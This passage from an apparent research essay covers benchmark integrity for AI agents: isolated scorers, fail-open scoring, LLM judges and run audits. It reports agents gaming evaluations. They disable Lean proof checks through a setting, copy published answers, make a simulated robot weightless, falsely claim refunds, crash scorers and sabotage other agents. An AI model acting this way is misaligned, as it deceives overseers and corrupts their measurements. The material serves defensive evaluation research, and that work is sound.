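During the tests, the agents still received the feedback that had misled the original model. Because they rejected more often, they were told more than three times as often that a rejection was wrong, but they rarely changed their behaviour in response. A trained agent also kept to its behaviour with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The separate signal for task-solving seems to help, since a version without it solved 80.8% of its tasks after four rounds of training updates, compared with 86.7% for the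 full method.

Following the rule perfectly in this version of the game means never approving any work, so the low figures alone do not show that the agents became good reviewers. A second version, in which the log could be sent, is more informative. Trained agents accepted the work in 92.3% of cases once the complete log arrived, about the same as before. But they accepted correct work without a complete log in 33% of their verdicts, down from 47.5%. Some of these acceptances followed logs that were nearly complete or differed only in format.

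In this game, mechanism sandboxing would be a simpler solution. A program outside the agents can tell whether the log arrived, so the environment could block any acceptance without it. The environment could also deliver the log itself rather than rely on the agents' messages. Training is more useful where the operator cannot enforce the rule directly during use. It still requires a reliable check during training, and Luo and colleagues say their method does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess.

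### Isolating agents from one another

Protecting the scorer from a group of agents is easier than protecting the agents from each other. By default, BenchShield treats all agents as one untrusted party, which helps protect the scorer but not the agents.

BenchShield sorts files and other resources by which party controls them, such as the agents or the scorer. If A and B count as one party, both their route plans belong to "the agents". B is then allowed to rewrite A's plan, because an agent may change an agent's file, and B reading A's private instructions does not count as a leak. A run can therefore pass every check even if B sabotaged A throughout.

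Specifying the agents' roles does not fully solve this, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A full role-by-role guarantee would need several additions:

- a separate write set, read set and submission for each agent;
- a reliable record of which agent performed each action, so that B cannot act under A's name;
- a list of the ways in which each agent may affect each other agent;
- a check that nothing else B does changes what A sees or what A scores.

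The last item is noninterference between agents. With $n$ agents, it has to hold in both directions for every pair, which gives $n(n-1)$ requirements. There are 90 requirements for ten couriers and 999,000 for a thousand. The operator would probably write one rule for each kind of agent and have a program apply it to all the pairs.

When agents must be completely isolated, checking every pair is enough to show that no group of agents can affect what an agent outside the group sees. Suppose deleting B's actions never changes what A sees, and deleting C's actions never does either. Then deleting both cannot change it, because one can delete B's actions first and then C's.

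That reasoning stops working once the operator permits some influence, as it must in any shared building. Suppose the operator lets each courier block a doorway for at most one minute an hour. Sixty couriers taking turns could keep A out all day, even though every pair of couriers respects the rule. The doorway needs a limit on the total time it is blocked, just as the charging circuit needs a limit on its total.

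## When the separation holds and the score is still wrong

Suppose the operator has put the scorer out of the couriers' reach and limited what each courier can change. Courier B then carries four empty boxes to the bay. Each box has a proper label, so the snapshot lists four parcels and B gets 4 credits. B has stayed within its write set, and scoring is still separate from action.

The scoring rule counts labels instead of the goods the operator wanted. It lacks what Zheng and colleagues call *semantic adequacy*, the last condition on their list. Isolation also doesn't prevent *fail-open* scoring, in which a crash, a timeout or a missing result counts as a pass.

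### Missing results that count as passes

τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks such as changing airline tickets. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose. A customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, for example, and the agent should refuse. The scorer checks the final state of the airline's records, but an agent that returns nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that always returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

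The same thing could happen in the warehouse. If 4 of 10 parcels have nonexistent addresses and should stay on the shelf, a courier that never moves is scored as handling those 4 correctly. The operator can prevent this by requiring couriers to put such parcels on a returns shelf, so that doing nothing no longer counts as correct.

Fail-open scoring is often the last step of a longer exploit. In the recorded runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 110 exploits began with one kind of weakness and ended with another. The step from control of the scorer's files to a fail-open result occurred 21 times, and the step from an undeclared input to a fail-open result occurred 13 times. Isolation may block one way of causing a failure, but the scorer will still pass failures caused in other ways.

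Operators can find many of these faults with little effort by giving the scorer an empty submission, an unreadable one and one that makes it crash. None should pass. Counting every crash as a failure would be unfair to an honest courier when a scanner jams. But if a crash produces no verdict and B gets another attempt, B can crash the scorer whenever it expects a low score. The operator therefore has to find out whether B's submission caused the crash.

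### Submissions that do not mean what they should

A scorer reduces everything about a piece of work to one number, so very different pieces of work can get the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed scorer rates equally. It measures the error as

$$\Delta = r^* - \tilde{r}$$

where $r^*$ is the true value of the work and $\tilde{r}$ is the score. For an empty box, $r^* = 0$ and $\tilde{r} = 1$, so $\Delta = -1$. If the operator starts weighing the boxes, B can fill them with bricks. Each new check rules out some worthless submissions, but the operator cannot easily tell whether any are left.

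Zheng and colleagues describe two cases from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3 in which an isolated scorer gave full marks to a run that did not deserve them. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The scorer applied the agent's changes to the source files, rebuilt the project from scratch and checked the result. But the changes included a setting that switched off part of the check, along with a proof step that the full check would have rejected.

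This breaks condition I2, because the agent controlled a setting that belonged to the scoring. It also breaks I7, because passing the check no longer meant that the agent had proved the theorem. The scorer could not detect this, because the submission controlled how it was checked. It is as if B had attached a form to its boxes telling the inspector not to weigh them, and the inspector had obeyed. Banning this one setting would still let the agent change others. A more general fix is for the scorer to use only its own settings and accept only the proof from the agent.

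In the other case, the agent that downloaded published answers was supposed to work out which entries in a telecom company's messy billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the correct groupings in a public repository, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. This breaks I1, because the agent saw protected information. It also breaks I7 again, because the operator wanted to measure whether the agent could work out the groupings itself.

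The scorer could not detect the copying because the submitted file was correct. Another agent received the same score for a program that matched the records without copying. The operator needs evidence about the run to tell the two apart.

### Language models as scorers

Many tasks have no simple test, so operators ask a language model to judge the result. The text in a permitted submission may then sway the judge. For example, B could fill a box with rubbish and attach a confident note about its contents. Researchers deliberately changed the agents' reasoning in the experiment with rewritten diaries, but judges also make such mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them.

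Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 recorded customer-service runs by eight model families. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success, such as reporting a refund that was not in the company's records. Advani then tested whether five language models, acting as judges, could distinguish these false successes from real ones. The judges were scored on how likely they were to rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of 25 judge and prompt combinations reached 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, did not improve on that score.

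The judges did even worse at separating false successes from honest failures, with values between 0.18 and 0.30. They tended to rate agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success. Training agents on these verdicts would probably teach them to make false claims.

Confident language is only part of the explanation. In a second set of runs, where agents left no closing message, the best judge reached just 0.54. The judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read information and changed nothing.

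LLM judges do better in other tests. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 931 runs in which agents operated Android phones. Across six judging methods and five language models, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple method that showed the judge a sample of screenshots did as well as most of the elaborate ones. The human annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels before discussing their differences, so some of these runs are hard even for people to judge.

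The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues included all kinds of failure, while Advani's first test used only failures in which the agent claimed to have succeeded. Most of Wang and colleagues' judges also had screenshots, which come from the phone rather than the agent's account of its work. Both studies used models that are no longer the strongest, so current judges may do better.

A judge with 90% accuracy may still not be accurate enough for training, because training can make a rare exploit common. Suppose a judge's only weakness is that it always accepts empty boxes with a neat note. Its measured accuracy will be high while few couriers deliver such boxes, but a courier trained on its verdicts can learn to deliver only empty boxes with neat notes.

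A second judge can catch some errors. For *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second language model re-examined passes that showed certain warning signs and withdrew 143 that the evidence did not support. The most common error was giving credit to an agent stuck in a loop. In other cases, the first model counted text that looked like tool use as actual tool use, or failed open by giving credit to a run that had timed out.

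### How often protected tests are faulty

Fixed tests that agents cannot see or change are often wrong too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repair problems, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

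OpenAI chose the 138 problems for the audit because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are one reason a model might fail, so the share of faulty problems in this group is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 138 were faulty, which is 16% of the full 500. That figure is a minimum because nobody audited the rest.

Most of the faults caused tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task did not mention. One test required a function with a specific name, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not include.

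Tests that accept bad work make problems look easy, so looking only at problems that a model often failed is a poor way to find them. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study of this fault, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair.

Overly strict tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes, and the hidden test required that detail. A model that has memorized the published solution can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

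OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. In one review, agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

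The LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an informal audit of the entire set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's figures, which also include tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The investigating agents reported that fault in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, so even careful reviewers disagree about how often a test is too lenient.

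The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Those passes may come from lenient tests, from guessing or remembering what a strict test required, or from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

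### Auditing the run as well as the result

Zheng and colleagues propose checking how an agent obtained its result as well as the result itself. In BenchShield, the evaluation system records the agent's actions, its submission, the scorer's input and the source of the reported score. Language models then review parts of this record, each answering a narrow question.

In one case, an agent had to write a program that plans movements for a simulated two-legged robot. The program it submitted also made the robot nearly weightless, so that almost any movement would pass the scorer's physics checks. The agent never edited the robot's file directly, and the change would happen only when the scorer ran the program. An auditing model reviewed the program and its edit history. One edit had repaired the tampering so that it would work during scoring, which makes an innocent explanation very unlikely.

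BenchShield reports its finding separately from the score. This preserves the separation and lets the operator decide what to do about a run that passed the test but failed the audit.

The table gives the full results of Zheng and colleagues' test on 144 runs. A verdict counts as correct if it identifies an honest run as honest, notes any weakness the task had, and identifies an exploit as an exploit.

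| Kind of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run without an exploitable weakness | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run on a task with a weakness | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 121 | 5 | 18 |

The system was right in 96% of the 126 runs on which it gave a verdict, or 84% of all 144 runs. It never certified an exploit as clean. For the two exploits it got wrong, it warned that the task had a weakness but did not find that the agent had used it.

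The test favoured the system in some respects. The 34 runs in the first row only carried out each task's reference solution, the exploits were replays of known ones, and cheating was far more common than it may be in practice. If 20 of 1,000 runs on tasks with a weakness were exploits, the system would flag about 17 of them at the rates in the table, along with about 59 honest runs. People would still have to review the flagged runs before punishing anyone.

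Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the agent's own transcript was enough to detect exploits. They gave a language model the task, the transcript and the score for 40 other runs, without the system's records. It was right only 36% of the time, missing 65% of the exploits and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, but 40 runs are too few to show that the model was clearly worse. The result also can't be compared directly with the 96%, because the runs were different and the model had to answer yes or no every time.

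A transcript shows what an agent tried, but often not whether the attempt affected the score. In the Lean case, for example, the agent also tried to edit some stored files and then gave up, and that edit never reached the scorer. Transcripts may be enough when an auditor knows which tricks to look for, as in Thaman's benchmark, where applying fixed rules to the agents' logs produced few errors.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) combines an isolated scorer with an audit. Agents try to improve on published machine-learning results without access to the final test data. A separate agent scores their work with a standard program, and a third inspects every run for attempts to game the evaluation. The researchers checked this auditor against human judgment, which matters because auditing models can make mistakes too.

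When there are several agents, the audit also needs a record of what each one did. If agent B empties a parcel before agent A picks it up and delivers it, an auditor who sees only the bay would blame A.

### Why separation is still worth having

Separation is still necessary even though a perfectly isolated scorer may reward empty boxes, because a better scoring rule would be useless if B could edit its result. Isolation also addresses many known weaknesses. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in the benchmark AutoLab that agents could pass without the intended ability. In 19 of them, the cause was exposed hidden data or a fault in the scoring process, and the paper lists isolation among the most urgent repairs.

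Separation also narrows what reviewers have to judge. When agents cannot change the tests, a single review of a test is useful for every agent that takes it. Otherwise, a reviewer has to ask in every run whether the test was still the right one. This is why OpenAI's engineers could examine each SWE-bench test once instead of repeating the work for every model.

The operator of the warehouse can likewise concentrate on the boxes at the bay. If one in five of B's boxes is empty, opening ten at random will reveal at least one empty box with a probability of

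$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

This works only if B cannot choose which boxes the operator opens or fill the empty ones after the snapshot, and separation prevents both.
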